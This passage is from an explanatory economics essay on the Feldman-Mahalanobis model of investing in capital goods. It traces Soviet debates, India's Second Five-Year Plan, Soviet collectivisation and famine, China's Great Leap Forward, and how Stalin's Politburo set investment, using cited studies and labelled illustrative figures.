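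In the model, the resources for new machines come from the machine-making sector itself. In the Soviet Union of the 1920s that sector was small and worn out, and more than 20 million peasant households ran the farms. The economist Evgeny Preobrazhensky, of the Communist Party's left wing, argued that industry would have to draw resources from the peasants for a time.

*The New Economics* (1926), which includes Preobrazhensky's *On Primary Socialist Accumulation*, compares the start of socialist industry with the birth of capitalism. Early capitalist workshops could each prove themselves against craftsmen separately, so they needed little capital to begin with. Preobrazhensky thought socialist industry could show its advantages only once the state had re-equipped all of it. Until then it would be weaker than its capitalist rivals, and he considered getting through this period quickly a matter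 of life and death. Relying on industry's own surplus might take far too long. The state should therefore "take more, not less, from the small-scale producers than capitalism took", though he expected the producers to have larger incomes from which to take it.

He listed many ways to do this, including taxes, railway charges, bank lending, printing money and the state's monopoly of foreign trade. Prices were the most important. Suppose a coat costs a peasant 10 sacks of grain and the state raises the price to 15. A peasant who wants a coat now hands over 5 more sacks, which the state can feed to construction workers or sell abroad to buy machines.

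But peasants could also refuse to buy industrial goods. Industrial prices had already soared relative to farm prices in the summer of 1923, and according to Spulber, this angered peasants and endangered the supply of grain to the towns. The party leadership forced industrial prices back down and, early in 1924, rejected the left's programme. When it took up much of that programme at the end of the decade, it dealt with the peasants' power to refuse by forcing them into collective farms. Preobrazhensky may also have been wrong about the source of the surplus. In *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition*, Harrison concludes that the labour the state drew into its own sector apparently mattered more than the goods it took.

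Preobrazhensky did see a limit to the squeeze on industrial workers. In *On the Economics of Industrialization*, another extract from the same book, he writes that a working class in power can't treat its own labour and health the way capitalists had, and that this limits how fast a socialist state can accumulate. He expected workers to hold down their own wages through "conscious self-restraint". That leaves open what happens when the workers and the officials who speak for them disagree about how much restraint is enough.

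The economist Lev Shanin wanted the opposite order. By his estimate, capital earned 15% a year in farming and 6% in industry. Over three years, 100 units of capital would grow to 119 if moved into industry immediately, or to 152 if left in farming, and the state could then take some of the farming proceeds for industry. Nikolai Bukharin, who later led the party's right wing, thought Shanin's plan would delay heavy industry for too long, but he agreed that the state could collect more from peasants later if it took less now.

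Shanin's reasoning is closer to Feldman's than it looks, because both tell the planner to put resources first where they multiply fastest. In a closed economy, that may be the machine-making sector. In a country that can trade grain for machines, growing wheat is also a way to get machines, and perhaps a better one than making them at home. Feldman recognised this and wrote that with free trade a country could choose its mix of industries almost at will. But he thought "capitalist encirclement" forced the Soviet Union to plan largely as if its economy were closed.

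### Bazarov's warnings

Vladimir Bazarov, another Gosplan economist, thought his colleagues had drawn the wrong lesson from the fast growth of the mid-1920s. He complained in *On "Recovery Processes" in General* that the growth figures had led some of them into "the most fantastic optimism". Repairing an old factory is cheap and quick, but a country eventually runs out of old factories to repair.

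He described the recovery with an equation in which growth depends on how far output is below its pre-war level. If output grows by 20% a year at half that level, it grows by 10% at three-quarters and 4% at nine-tenths.

Bazarov's *On the Methodology for Drafting Perspective Plans* (1926) raises a problem that the Feldman-Mahalanobis model leaves out. In the model, machines built this year start producing next year, but Bazarov pointed out that new plants would take several years to build. If the country put all its industrial investment into them, output would stand still in the meantime, while construction workers earned wages and wanted goods to buy. He thought the state would have to spend heavily on obsolete factories to keep goods coming, even though this was wasteful in the long run.

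He also thought that a government that had come to power in the name of workers and peasants, and depended on them, couldn't hold down their living standards as far as capitalists had. Soviet wages would have to rise a little faster than the intensity of work, while under capitalism they always rose more slowly. So a socialist country would invest a smaller share of its income than a capitalist country at the same stage of development, and would have to make up for it by investing better.

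Bazarov was making a forecast about politics, and he underestimated what the state could do. Once its leaders were willing to use enough force, they pushed the investment share far above what he had thought possible.

His advice on what to build holds up better. In *Principles of Long-Range Planning* (1928), he proposed starting with consumer goods and those capital goods that already had a mass market, and buying the rest abroad, because modern methods were profitable only at large scale. A plant that made small numbers of a specialised machine would be out of date before it opened, and the country would then have to run it at a loss or scrap it. He made an exception for defence.

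The debate ended with arrests. Boiarskii's *Diminishing Growth Rates of the Soviet Economy* (1930) calls Bazarov's work "theoretical sabotage" and says the secret police were already holding some of the people it criticizes. Lewin's *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* says that by that year an opinion about growth rates could lead to a show trial and prison.

Boiarskii had a fair objection to using Bazarov's curve beyond the recovery, because the curve never rises above the level of 1913 and a country that builds new factories has no reason to stop there. But Bazarov didn't regard 1913 as a permanent ceiling, and his 1926 paper works through an example in which output triples. Growth also did slow down. Spulber gives official rates for heavy industry of 28.5% a year in the First Five-Year Plan, 19% in the second and 15% in the third, which the war cut short. Optimists in 1928 had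 forecast 26% a year for fifteen years. Many things contributed to the slowdown, so it doesn't prove Bazarov's equation right, but by then nobody at Gosplan could safely say that a target was too high.

### India's Second Five-Year Plan

India, a democracy with a free press and a large private sector, tried to put machines before consumer goods. Mahalanobis drafted the framework for India's Second Five-Year Plan (1956–1961). He proposed sending about a third of all investment to industries that made capital goods, so his λ was roughly 0.33.

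The government planned to spend 48 billion rupees. It gave 18.5% to industry and mining, up from under 8% in the First Plan, and most of that money went to heavy industry, including three large steelworks built with Soviet, West German and British help. Transport got 29%. The share for agriculture and community development fell from 15% to 12%, although irrigation had a separate budget. The planners wanted to raise investment from about 7% of national income to 11%. For consumer goods, they relied heavily on village workshops and hand-weaving, which used little capital and employed many people.

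India's national income grew by about 20% over the plan's five years, short of the 25% target but far faster than it ever had under British rule. Steel production reached little more than half its target, and wholesale prices rose by around 30%. Within two years India had spent much more foreign currency than the planners had allowed for all five, mostly on imported machinery and food. The government cut the plan back to its core projects and turned to foreign lenders, and the United States supplied large amounts of wheat on easy terms.

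The Bombay economists C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda warned in 1956 that the plan neglected wage goods, the food, cloth and other basics that workers buy with their pay. People who leave their villages to build a steelworks still need food, which the steelworks doesn't produce. Saurabh (1985), in *The Indian and Chinese Growth Experience as Case Studies*, calls an ample surplus of wage goods an unstated but crucial assumption of the Feldman-Mahalanobis model.

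Suppose that in the numerical example each unit of output takes one worker in either sector. At the start, 100 workers share 80 units of consumer goods, or 0.8 each. In year 20 of the 0.6 plan, 980 workers make 548 units of machines and 432 of consumer goods. That leaves only 0.44 units of consumer goods per worker. Total consumption has grown more than fivefold, but consumption per worker has nearly halved. The country as a whole may still be better off if the new workers were previously unemployed and hungry. But those who already had jobs would have to accept much less, and they might not. If robots did the work of the additional workers, the plan would not face this obstacle.

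Critics also objected that the planners dismissed trade. The model describes a closed economy, and Mahalanobis assumed that India couldn't expand its exports much. If India could have sold more textiles abroad, it could have bought machines with the proceeds, and the fixed division between the sectors would have mattered less. Export earnings did stagnate in the 1950s, which supporters of the plan took as confirmation. Critics replied that the government's own policies had discouraged exports and helped cause the stagnation.

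Five years is too short a time to judge a strategy that, even in theory, takes more than ten to pay off. The longer record is also hard to interpret, because India fought wars in 1962 and 1965 and then had two severe droughts. When the government cut public investment in the mid-1960s, many plants that made heavy equipment had few orders and, as the model assumes, couldn't switch to making consumer goods.

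### Who decides, according to Lange and Kalecki

Feldman left the choice among his plans to politics, and the Polish economist Oskar Lange thought this was unavoidable. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), Lange tried to show that a socialist economy could be as responsive to consumers as a market. People would choose their own jobs and purchases. A planning board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. Factory managers would respond to those prices, making more shoes and less bread if that was what people wanted.

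Lange admitted that adjusting prices in response to shortages wouldn't work for the reinvestment rate. Officials can tell from a queue outside a shop that shoes are too cheap, but they have no such sign of demand for consumer goods twenty years from now. The board would therefore decide how much to invest, and an interest rate would ration the money among managers. The total would reflect how the board, rather than consumers, weighed the present against the future. Lange conceded that this might leave people worse off. The only cure he saw was to leave all saving to individuals, which he thought hardly compatible with socialism. But he also thought a board that fixed investment could prevent slumps. By 1956, having seen Soviet-style planning in practice, he treated the choice of which industries to build as political too.

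Michał Kalecki, who advised Poland's planners, tried to describe how a government makes this decision. His *Introduction to the Theory of Growth in a Socialist Economy* (in volume 4 of his collected works, 1993) uses a "government decision curve". A government that raises investment gets faster growth but has to cut consumption now. Kalecki assumed that a government's resistance to further cuts rises with the share of output it already invests.

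Suppose again that capital yields 0.3 a year and that workers are plentiful. Moving 1% of output from consumption to investment then adds 0.3 percentage points to growth. The more a country already invests, the less consumption is left, and the more the same move hurts. The last column of this table gives invented figures for how much growth a government might demand before cutting consumption by 1%.

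| Share of output invested | Growth gained from a 1% cut in consumption | Growth the government demands |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 points | 0.14 points |
| 30% | 0.21 points | 0.21 points |
| 40% | 0.18 points | 0.28 points |

This government stops at 30%. If capital yielded 1.0 a year, the government would go on to 59% without caring any less about consumers.

Kalecki's approach is more realistic than having economists calculate a single best rate for everyone, but it still treats consumption only as taking resources away from growth. In *Development Goals*, the Polish economist Grzegorz Kołodko argues that consumption also stimulates development, so a country can sometimes grow faster with a lower reinvestment rate. That is plausible where workers are tired, badly housed and short of things to buy with their wages.

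The curve also represents the government's own resistance, and Kalecki's model doesn't explain why that resistance should rise. It might rise because the government cares about the people it governs, or fears them. If neither were true and the government in the example kept demanding only 0.14 points however little people had left, it would invest 53% of output, or 86% if capital yielded 1.0 a year.

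## What did putting capital goods first cost, and what did it gain?

Between 1928 and 1937, Stalin's government shifted nearly 30% of Soviet output from private consumption to investment and government purchases, and the reinvestment rate doubled. These are the American economist Abram Bergson's estimates, which Gregory and Harrison (2004) cite in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001), the economic historian Robert Allen reports a steeper rise in the rate, from 8% in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s.

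China attempted a faster version from 1958. Both countries built a great deal of heavy industry, and millions of peasants starved in both. Economists still argue about how large the gains were, and about how much of the suffering came from the high reinvestment rate itself and how much from how the two governments obtained food.

### What Soviet people got to consume

In 1940 the Soviet Union made 4.5 times as much pig iron as in 1928, 9 times as much electricity and 20 times as many machine tools, according to slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* GDP per head rose by 80%.

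But the factories used their new equipment poorly. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013), the fuller paper that followed the slides, reports that capital outside farming grew by a factor of 4.4 over those twelve years and the workforce there by a factor of 3.7, but output by a factor of only 2.75. Each unit of capital therefore yielded over a third less than at the start, whereas Feldman had hoped the yield would more than double.

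Growth figures for these years also depend heavily on the prices used to value output. Suppose a country makes 10 machines and 50 sacks of grain, and later 40 machines and 45 sacks. People have 10% less grain, but total output has grown by 145% if a machine is valued at 5 sacks, or by 79% if it is valued at 2 sacks because mass production has made machines cheaper.

Bergson and the economist Janet Chapman concluded around 1960 that consumption per head fell during industrialisation and didn't regain its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of the book *Farm to Factory* (2003), Allen instead estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s.

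Allen accepts that real wages fell in most urban jobs. Average consumption can still rise if enough people move from poor villages to better-paid towns. Suppose 80 peasants consume 10 units each and 20 townspeople consume 30 each. Then 15 peasants move to town, where consumption drops to 27 each. The remaining peasants gain nothing and the original townspeople lose a tenth, but average consumption rises by 14% because the migrants consume almost three times as much as before. Allen thinks most of the Soviet increase in consumption went to people who made this move.

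The evidence on food is contradictory. Allen calculates that available calories per person rose from 2,500 a day in the late 1920s to 2,900 in the late 1930s. But *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022) reports that the historian R. W. Davies and colleagues reject Allen's estimate of how much farm output was left for people to eat, and rely instead on Soviet surveys of what households ate. Such surveys show some decline between the 1920s and the 1930s, and one study of them finds that farm families ate 20% fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s.

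The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If farm families made up 60% of the population and started at 2,500 calories a day, a 20% cut would leave them with 2,000. Everyone else would then need more than 4,200 to bring the average up to 2,900. The surveys also had flaws, but Allen's estimate of the rise in food consumption looks too high.

Other measures of welfare were mixed. Life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women during the 1930s, according to the estimates Allen uses. The state also greatly expanded schools and medical care. Housing got worse because the government put its cement and steel into factories while millions of people moved to the towns. Living space in towns shrank from almost 6 square metres per person in the mid-1920s to between 4 and 5 in 1940, and many families lived in a single room of a communal flat.

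### How grain collection led to famine

The government began forcing peasants into collective farms at the end of 1929, after they had sold it less grain than it wanted. It then took grain at prices far below what buyers would pay. The black-market price of grain was more than twice the state's price in 1929 and 28 times the state's price in 1932, according to figures in Cheremukhin and colleagues. In March 1930 alone, 1.4 million peasants took part in more than 6,500 riots. The government also deported over 2 million people as kulaks, its term for richer peasants, including many of the best farmers.

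Peasants slaughtered much of their livestock, and many of the remaining animals starved as the state took the grain. The number of working horses fell from 27 million in 1928 to 16 million by July 1933. Tractors made up for less than half of the loss, even though making them used half of the country's high-quality steel in 1932. Much of the investment in tractors therefore raised the gross reinvestment rate but only replaced capital that government policy had destroyed.

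Gregory and Harrison describe how this turned into famine. Moscow could dictate how much land the collective farms sowed and what share of the crop they delivered, but not how much grew. As yields collapsed, the state took a larger share. Peasants who took food from the fields they worked faced severe punishments, including death. The state also brought in internal passports, which stopped hungry villagers from moving to the towns. It kept exporting grain to pay for imports. The grain it exported in 1932, about 1.7 million tonnes, could have fed more than 5 million people for a year.

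Historians' estimates of the deaths in 1932–33 range from 5 million to 10.8 million, according to Zhuravskaya and colleagues. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population.

An overall shortage of food doesn't explain the famine. Allen estimates that the country had 2,022 calories per person a day in 1932, almost the same as in 1929 (2,030), when there was no famine. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) finds that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to feed its own people.

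It is harder to say whether the state meant people to die. Gregory and Harrison side with the historians who think that Stalin's government blundered into the famine and then tried to limit the damage. But Markevich and colleagues find that regions with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates, even outside Ukraine. The state also planned to take more grain from those regions, and did. A region's farm productivity made no difference to its death rate. Blunders alone would not produce this pattern. It suggests that officials chose whom to take food from partly by ethnicity, though it doesn't prove that the government planned a famine from the start.

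### Allen's case for heavy industry

Allen built a model of the Soviet economy with about fifty equations, based on Feldman's, to find out which policies had raised output. Allen could change three policies in it separately. The first was the share of new capital goods that went into making more capital goods (λ in the Feldman-Mahalanobis model), which Allen estimates rose from 7% in the 1920s to 23% in the mid-1930s. The second was collectivisation. The third was the soft budget constraint, under which factories had output targets and could count on the state to cover their losses, so they hired people whose work brought in less than their wages.

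The simulations start in 1928, when GDP was 201 billion roubles and the capital stock outside farming was 136 billion, both at 1937 prices. Here is where they end up in 1939:

| Economy | GDP | Capital outside farming |
|---|---|---|
| λ of 7%, hard budgets, free farm markets | 241 | 163 |
| λ of 23%, hard budgets, free farm markets | 290 | 259 |
| λ of 23%, soft budgets, free farm markets | 348 | 318 |
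| λ of 23%, soft budgets, collective farms | 365 | 344 |
| Actual Soviet economy | 345 | 345 |

The emphasis on heavy industry raises GDP by 21%, and soft budgets add another 20%. Collectivisation adds only 5%, less than the amount by which the last simulation exceeds actual GDP. At every lower λ Allen tried, collective farms reduced GDP. Allen concludes that Stalin "was not necessary" for rapid growth, and that planners could have built heavy industry while peasants kept selling their grain freely.

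Allen also finds that a higher λ raised consumption per head by 1940, so Feldman's promise came true within about a decade. This happened because the Soviet villages of 1928 had millions of people with little useful work to do. When they moved to factories and building sites, the country could make more machines and more consumer goods at once. If everyone had already been busy, a higher λ would have meant giving up more consumption at first.

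These results therefore depend heavily on how many villagers were idle. The soft-budget result in particular assumes that factories would otherwise have hired only as many workers as they could employ profitably, and that the rest would have stayed unemployed. If those people would have found useful work elsewhere, the gain from soft budgets was smaller than Allen thinks.

### Stalin's economy against the tsars'

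Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski instead started with a textbook model of an economy without obstacles, in which people leave farming until one more worker is worth as much on a farm as in a factory. They estimated that in Russia from 1885 to 1913, an extra worker was worth about six times as much to consumers in a factory as on a farm. Economists call this gap between model and reality a wedge, and the team measured similar wedges for capital and saving.

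They then calculated how Russia would have developed if the Tsarist wedges had stayed the same and productivity had continued on its earlier trend. They projected both this imaginary economy and Stalin's beyond 1940 as if the Second World War had never happened. To compare the two, they calculated the percentage change in consumption that would have made people in one economy as well off as people in the other.

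They also tried a different alternative, in which the New Economic Policy (NEP) continued. Under this policy, which the government followed from 1921 to 1928, the state ran large industry but peasants could sell their crops freely. The table gives the gain or loss in consumption that Stalin's policies caused, compared with each alternative:

| Alternative | 1928–40 | Consumer from 1928 on | Consumer from 1940 on |
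|---|---|---|---|
| Tsarist economy | −24.1% | −1.0% | +16.5% |
| Tsarist economy with the actual capital of 1928 | −10.1% | +5.3% | +16.9% |
| NEP, industrial productivity grows 0.5% a year | −3.7% | +0.2% | +3.2% |
| NEP, industrial productivity grows 2% a year | −9.8% | −20.1% | −27.7% |

The first row contains the team's best-known figures, but it overstates the loss from Stalin's policies. War, revolution and civil war had left the country with much less capital in 1928 than it would have had on the Tsarist trend, which accounts for 14 percentage points of the 24% loss. The second row removes the effect of that shortfall, and the small loss for the 1928 consumer becomes a 5% gain.

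The NEP rows are more relevant to the choice Soviet leaders faced, because nobody in 1928 could bring back the economy of 1913. But the method can't settle much, because the result depends on how fast industrial productivity would have grown under the NEP. The result is roughly equal at the Tsarist rate and a 20% loss at the rate Japan achieved between the wars. Cheremukhin and colleagues regard the slower Tsarist rate as the minimum for the NEP, and data from the 1920s are too poor to support a more precise estimate.

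The result for 1928 also depends on the discount rate, which is a value judgement. The team used about 4% a year, which gives the years 1928–40 about 41% of the weight over an infinite horizon. At 1%, closer to the rate economists gave in a survey by Drupp and colleagues, those years get 12%. If the later gain stayed at 16.5%, the lower rate would turn the 1% loss in the first row into a gain of about 10%.

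These calculations treat the consumer as an average person who lives forever, so they leave out the risk that someone born in a Ukrainian village in 1928 would die before the age of six. Cheremukhin and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring famine victims and political repression makes their estimates of the losses too low.

In the paper's breakdown of losses and gains, the policies that encouraged more investment lowered welfare by only 2.2% in 1928–40, and raised it by 9.9% for the generation that started in 1940. The fall in farm productivity lowered welfare by 15.4% in the first period. The exact figures deserve some caution because wedges measure policies indirectly. But Allen, who used a different model and took a much more favourable view of Soviet growth, also found that heavy investment was beneficial and that collectivisation was of little economic use. Most of the avoidable harm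 seems to have come from how the state took food and reorganised farming.

### How the results changed

The team later revised its explanation. The 2013 version credited Stalin's policies with breaking barriers that had kept people in the villages, such as communal land ownership. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014) found little sign that these barriers had mattered. The team now thought industrial monopolies had held Tsarist Russia back by limiting production to keep prices high. Soviet output targets forced factories to expand instead, and this explained nearly all of the movement of workers into industry.

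If monopoly was the problem, breaking up the cartels would have been a gentler way to fix it. In the 2014 model, a Tsarist economy without those distortions produces at least a third more industrial output than the Soviet Union, and a quarter more farm output in the famine years.

According to a survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, the version of the study published in 2017 kept the monopoly explanation and compared GDP per head rather than welfare. That version found that Stalin's economy followed much the same path as the Tsarist trend. The survey is not an independent judgement of the study, because Guriev is an author of both.

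Critics doubt that the Tsarist trend would have continued. Allen points out that Russian growth before 1914 relied on rising wheat prices, which collapsed between the wars, and that most other wheat exporters stagnated or declined. The economist Ivan Korolev used other countries' development to estimate how Russia would have developed without the 1917 revolution. In most versions of his estimate, Russia in the 1930s is below the level the Soviet Union reached. Zhuravskaya and colleagues note that these estimates grow less reliable with each year after 1917.

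The long-run gain also depends on how easily machines can replace workers. When Cheremukhin and colleagues assumed this was somewhat harder, the gain after 1940 dropped from about 16% to 6%. The economist Martin Weitzman estimated from Soviet data for the 1950s and 1960s that it was harder still, but Allen thinks those data reflect bad investment decisions rather than a limit of the technology.

### Did heavy industry win the war?

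None of these calculations includes heavy industry's contribution to the defeat of Nazi Germany. In February 1931, Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded in June 1941. In 1942, with much of its western territory occupied, the Soviet Union still built more tanks and aircraft than Germany.

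About 26.5 million Soviet people died in the war even though their country won it. Nazi planners intended to starve or expel tens of millions more. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy industry lowered the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points, and that defeat would have killed another 30 million people. Heavy industry would then have saved an expected 3 million lives. The peacetime models leave out this benefit, which could be very large. GDP comparisons also leave it out, because factories that make cloth and bread can't quickly switch to making tanks.

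The argument supports heavy industry much better than it supports Stalin's other policies. In Allen's simulations, an economy with free peasant farming has only 8% less industrial capital in 1939 than one with collective farms. Collectivisation also killed people who could have fought or worked in the war, and it used up steel to replace horses. The purges of 1937–38 removed experienced officers and engineers.

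Soviet leaders in 1928 also couldn't know what kind of war would come, or when. A government can always claim that another year of putting machines before consumer goods will make the country safer, and most such predictions, unlike Stalin's, are never tested.

### China's Great Leap Forward

China's leaders followed the Soviet example in their first five-year plan and then tried to outdo it. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged collective farms into communes of several thousand households each and aimed to overtake Britain in steel output within a few years. By official figures published later, the accumulation rate rose from 25% in 1957 to 44% in 1959. This is a net rate, based on a measure of national income that excludes many services, so it is not directly comparable with the Soviet figures.

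Officials moved so many people to industry that the farm workforce fell by about 38 million, or a fifth, in 1958. Tens of millions of people, many of them still officially farmers, spent that autumn making iron in backyard furnaces, often by melting down pots and tools. About 3 million of the 11 million tonnes of steel the country claimed for the year were useless. Meanwhile, part of a good harvest rotted in the fields because nobody was there to bring it in.

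Local officials competed to report miraculous crops to win praise and avoid being labelled rightists. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. Leaders believed the country had more grain than it could store, so they told communes to plant less, and the area sown with grain fell by about 9% in 1959. Communal kitchens encouraged people to eat as much as they liked.

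The state also based its demands on the inflated reports:

| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | Taken by the state, minus grain sold back to villages | Left in the countryside | Accumulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 34 | 161 | 25% |
| 1958 | 200 | 42 | 158 | 34% |
| 1959 | 170 | 48 | 122 | 44% |
| 1960 | 144 | 31 | 113 | 40% |
| 1961 | 148 | 26 | 122 | 19% |

Between 1957 and 1959, the grain left in China's countryside fell by 39 million tonnes, 25 million because the harvest was smaller and 14 million because the state collected more. The state used the grain it collected to feed a growing urban population and pay for imports. It exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959.

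Leaders had a chance to change course in the summer of 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao to criticise the Leap. Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against officials who shared his doubts. After that, a local official who reported hunger was in effect admitting to a political crime. When villages couldn't deliver the grain they had supposedly grown, officials accused peasants of hiding it, then searched their homes and beat them. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about 8 million people that had been a model for the communes, around 1 million died.

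Estimates of the death toll range from about 16 million to 45 million, and many scholars settle on around 30 million. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that moving labour and other resources out of farming caused about a third of the fall in grain output, and that excessive grain collection caused another 28% because underfed peasants couldn't work as hard. So the division in the table understates the role of collection, which also made the next harvest smaller. Bad weather contributed as well, but less than the government claimed at the time.

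Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared put more weight on how the state collected grain. They found that the countryside still had enough food on average to prevent mass starvation. Yet death rates were higher in places that grew more grain per person, the reverse of what happens in normal years.

Their explanation is that the state set each place's target based on the harvest it expected there and couldn't adjust the targets when harvests failed. Suppose two villages each need 60 units of grain to survive. One normally grows 120 and must deliver 50, while the other grows 80 and must deliver 10, so each keeps 70. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the targets stay the same, the richer village keeps 46 units and the poorer one 54. Both go hungry, but the richer village suffers more. Together they grew 160 units, 40 more than they need, so the state could have prevented the hunger by taking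 40 instead of 60.

Meng and colleagues attribute between a third and two-fifths of the deaths to this inflexibility. Cheremukhin and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the Soviet Union in 1931–33. Markevich and colleagues later found that Soviet death rates didn't depend on how productive a region's farms were, which makes this less likely.

China's industrial gains were mostly short-lived. Steel output rose from 5 million tonnes in 1957 to nearly 19 million in 1960, then fell to under 9 million in 1961 as the government abandoned projects it could no longer supply with food or materials. National income fell by almost 30% that year. China did industrialise over a longer period, and Zhuravskaya and colleagues summarise a further study by Cheremukhin's team, which finds that its growth in GDP per head ended up similar to the Soviet Union's. But most of the new Soviet plants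 were still working a decade later, while China's rushed steelmaking in 1958 produced little of lasting use.

### Who paid and who gained

Peasants bore most of the hardship in both countries. They grew the food, but the state had first claim on it and gave priority to towns and industry. They also had little chance to escape, because both governments restricted movement to the cities. When China ran short of grain for its towns, it sent about 20 million urban workers back to the villages.

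Soviet factory workers also suffered, through lower real wages and crowded housing, but the state generally kept them fed. The clearest winners of the 1930s were peasants who moved to the towns and stayed, along with people who rose into skilled or official jobs. In Allen's simulations, an investment boom lowers peasants' incomes when farms are collective, but not when peasants can sell freely. So Stalin's government could have spread the burden of the same investment more evenly, but chose not to.

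Later generations received much of the gain. Neither they nor most of the people who went hungry for their benefit had any part in the decision. The people who starved in 1933 or 1960 received none of the later gain, though a planner who adds up everyone's consumption can count it as compensation for the earlier loss.

Deaths can make living standards appear to improve by raising average consumption. If a famine kills ten of 100 people and cuts total consumption from 100 units to 95, consumption per head rises by almost 6%. Cheremukhin and colleagues avoid giving Stalin credit for this by assuming that their imaginary Tsarist Russia had the same reduced population, but their figures still measure only the survivors' welfare.

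## Who actually set the rate in the Soviet Union, and what held it back?

Each year Stalin and the Politburo, the ten or so men at the top of the Communist Party, decided how many roubles to spend on investment, but nobody in the government chose a reinvestment rate. The share of output that went into new capital then depended on building costs, the harvest and how hard people worked.

*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, concludes that in the 1930s the Politburo steered the economy mainly by deciding how much to invest and who got the money. Before Russia opened many of those archives in the early 1990s, most Western economists assumed that Soviet leaders aimed at output, and that investment followed from the amount of steel or coal they wanted. That assumption fits the drafting of the First Five-Year Plan, when Gosplan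 started from targets for steel and electricity.

### Three targets

The Politburo consistently set three targets, all of which served investment: the investment budget in roubles, the amount of grain to collect, and the use of foreign currency. The budget gave ministries and regions money for construction and machinery. The state bought grain cheaply from the peasants and sold it for much more, which helped fund the budget. Grain exports also earned foreign currency, which Stalin personally directed to imports of capital goods rather than the luxuries some party leaders wanted.

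A budget in roubles is a poor measure of how much the country is building. If the Politburo raises the budget from 20 billion to 25 billion roubles and building costs also rise by a quarter, the country gets no more factories than before. Officials had meant to plan investment in physical quantities of building materials and machines. In practice they handed out "investment roubles", and nobody seemed to know how much real investment resulted. Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, reports that researchers found no figures at constant prices in the records and had to use Western estimates. Many approved projects lacked the required cost estimate. When Gosplan, the finance ministry or the state bank tried to control costs, producers accused them of sabotaging vital work.

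The historian R. W. Davies describes in *Making Economic Policy* how Soviet leaders set the investment figure for 1936. In July 1935 the head of Gosplan, Valery Mezhlauk, proposed 19 billion roubles, nearly 30% less than in 1935. This would have left a budget surplus and about 10 billion roubles for lowering prices. Stalin suggested 22 billion. Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, asked him to stop there to strengthen the rouble and keep building costs down. A few days later Stalin told him the figure was now 27 billion, or 25 billion if building costs fell as planned, because schools, light industry, defence, health and a canal project all needed more. The ministries kept pushing for more through the winter, and the final plan came to 35 billion, 84% more than Mezhlauk had proposed.

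In the letters Davies quotes, Stalin and Molotov argue about roubles and who needs them, but not about the share of output to invest or how much later consumption that investment would bring. No member of the Politburo had training in economics. Gregory and Harrison suggest that the members thought about the long term in phrases like "urgently" and "with maximum speed", so they probably relied on rules of thumb. They don't seem to have raised Ramsey's question of how to weigh present against future well-being.

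### The effort constraint

Gregory and Harrison use a simple model to explain why Stalin didn't cut consumption to the bare minimum, even though he wanted as much investment as possible.

The law required everyone able to work to do so, which fixes the number of workers. Output therefore depends on their effort, which depends on what their wages buy. At a wage they consider fair, they work as hard as they ever will. If they get less, some turn up late or drunk, work slowly or stay at home. At a low enough wage, which economists call the reservation wage, they stop working and may rebel. The ruler's surplus is output minus what the workers consume, and it pays for investment and defence.

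The figures in this table are invented. The fair wage is 70 and the reservation wage is 40.

| Workers' consumption | Effort (% of maximum) | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 70 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 65 | 99 | 99 | 34 |
| 60 | 97 | 97 | 37 |
| 55 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| 50 | 76 | 76 | 26 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

Output is highest when the ruler pays 70 in wages, but the surplus is largest at 60, because the cut saves 10 units and reduces output by only 3. Cutting wages below 60 loses more output than it saves.

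Paying too little is also more dangerous than paying too much. If the ruler means to pay 60 but pays 75, the surplus falls to 25. If the ruler pays 45, the surplus falls to 10, and workers may strike. A ruler who can't be sure how workers will react should therefore pay a little more than 60.

The fair wage can also change. Suppose newspapers boast about record output, and workers decide they deserve 5 units more for the same effort. The largest possible surplus then drops from 37 to 32, and the ruler has to cut investment or military spending.

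The model explains why the resistance in Kalecki's decision curve would rise even in a government that cares nothing for its people.

### Did Stalin behave this way?

Much of Stalin's behaviour fits this account. Consumer supplies were among the most frequent items on the Politburo's agenda, and Stalin called the provisioning of workers one of "the most contested issues" it dealt with. When productivity fell, he took it as a sign that workers were getting less than the year before, and he personally ordered consumer goods to the cities affected. The Politburo decided on retail prices and even the opening of new shops. Secret police informers reported on strikes, complaints and graffiti on factory walls.

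Open protest got results too. In April 1932 textile workers in the Ivanovo region, north-east of Moscow, went on strike after the government cut their bread rations. The police arrested the leaders, but the government also sent food, and within weeks it lowered its grain targets and let peasants sell their surplus at market prices.

The Politburo also cut the investment budget in 1933 and 1937, though nothing obvious forced it to. The official reasons were inflation and rising building costs, but Gregory and Harrison think the leaders were afraid of squeezing workers too hard. These explanations overlap, because when the state pays more builders without producing more consumer goods, prices rise or shops run out, and workers' wages buy less.

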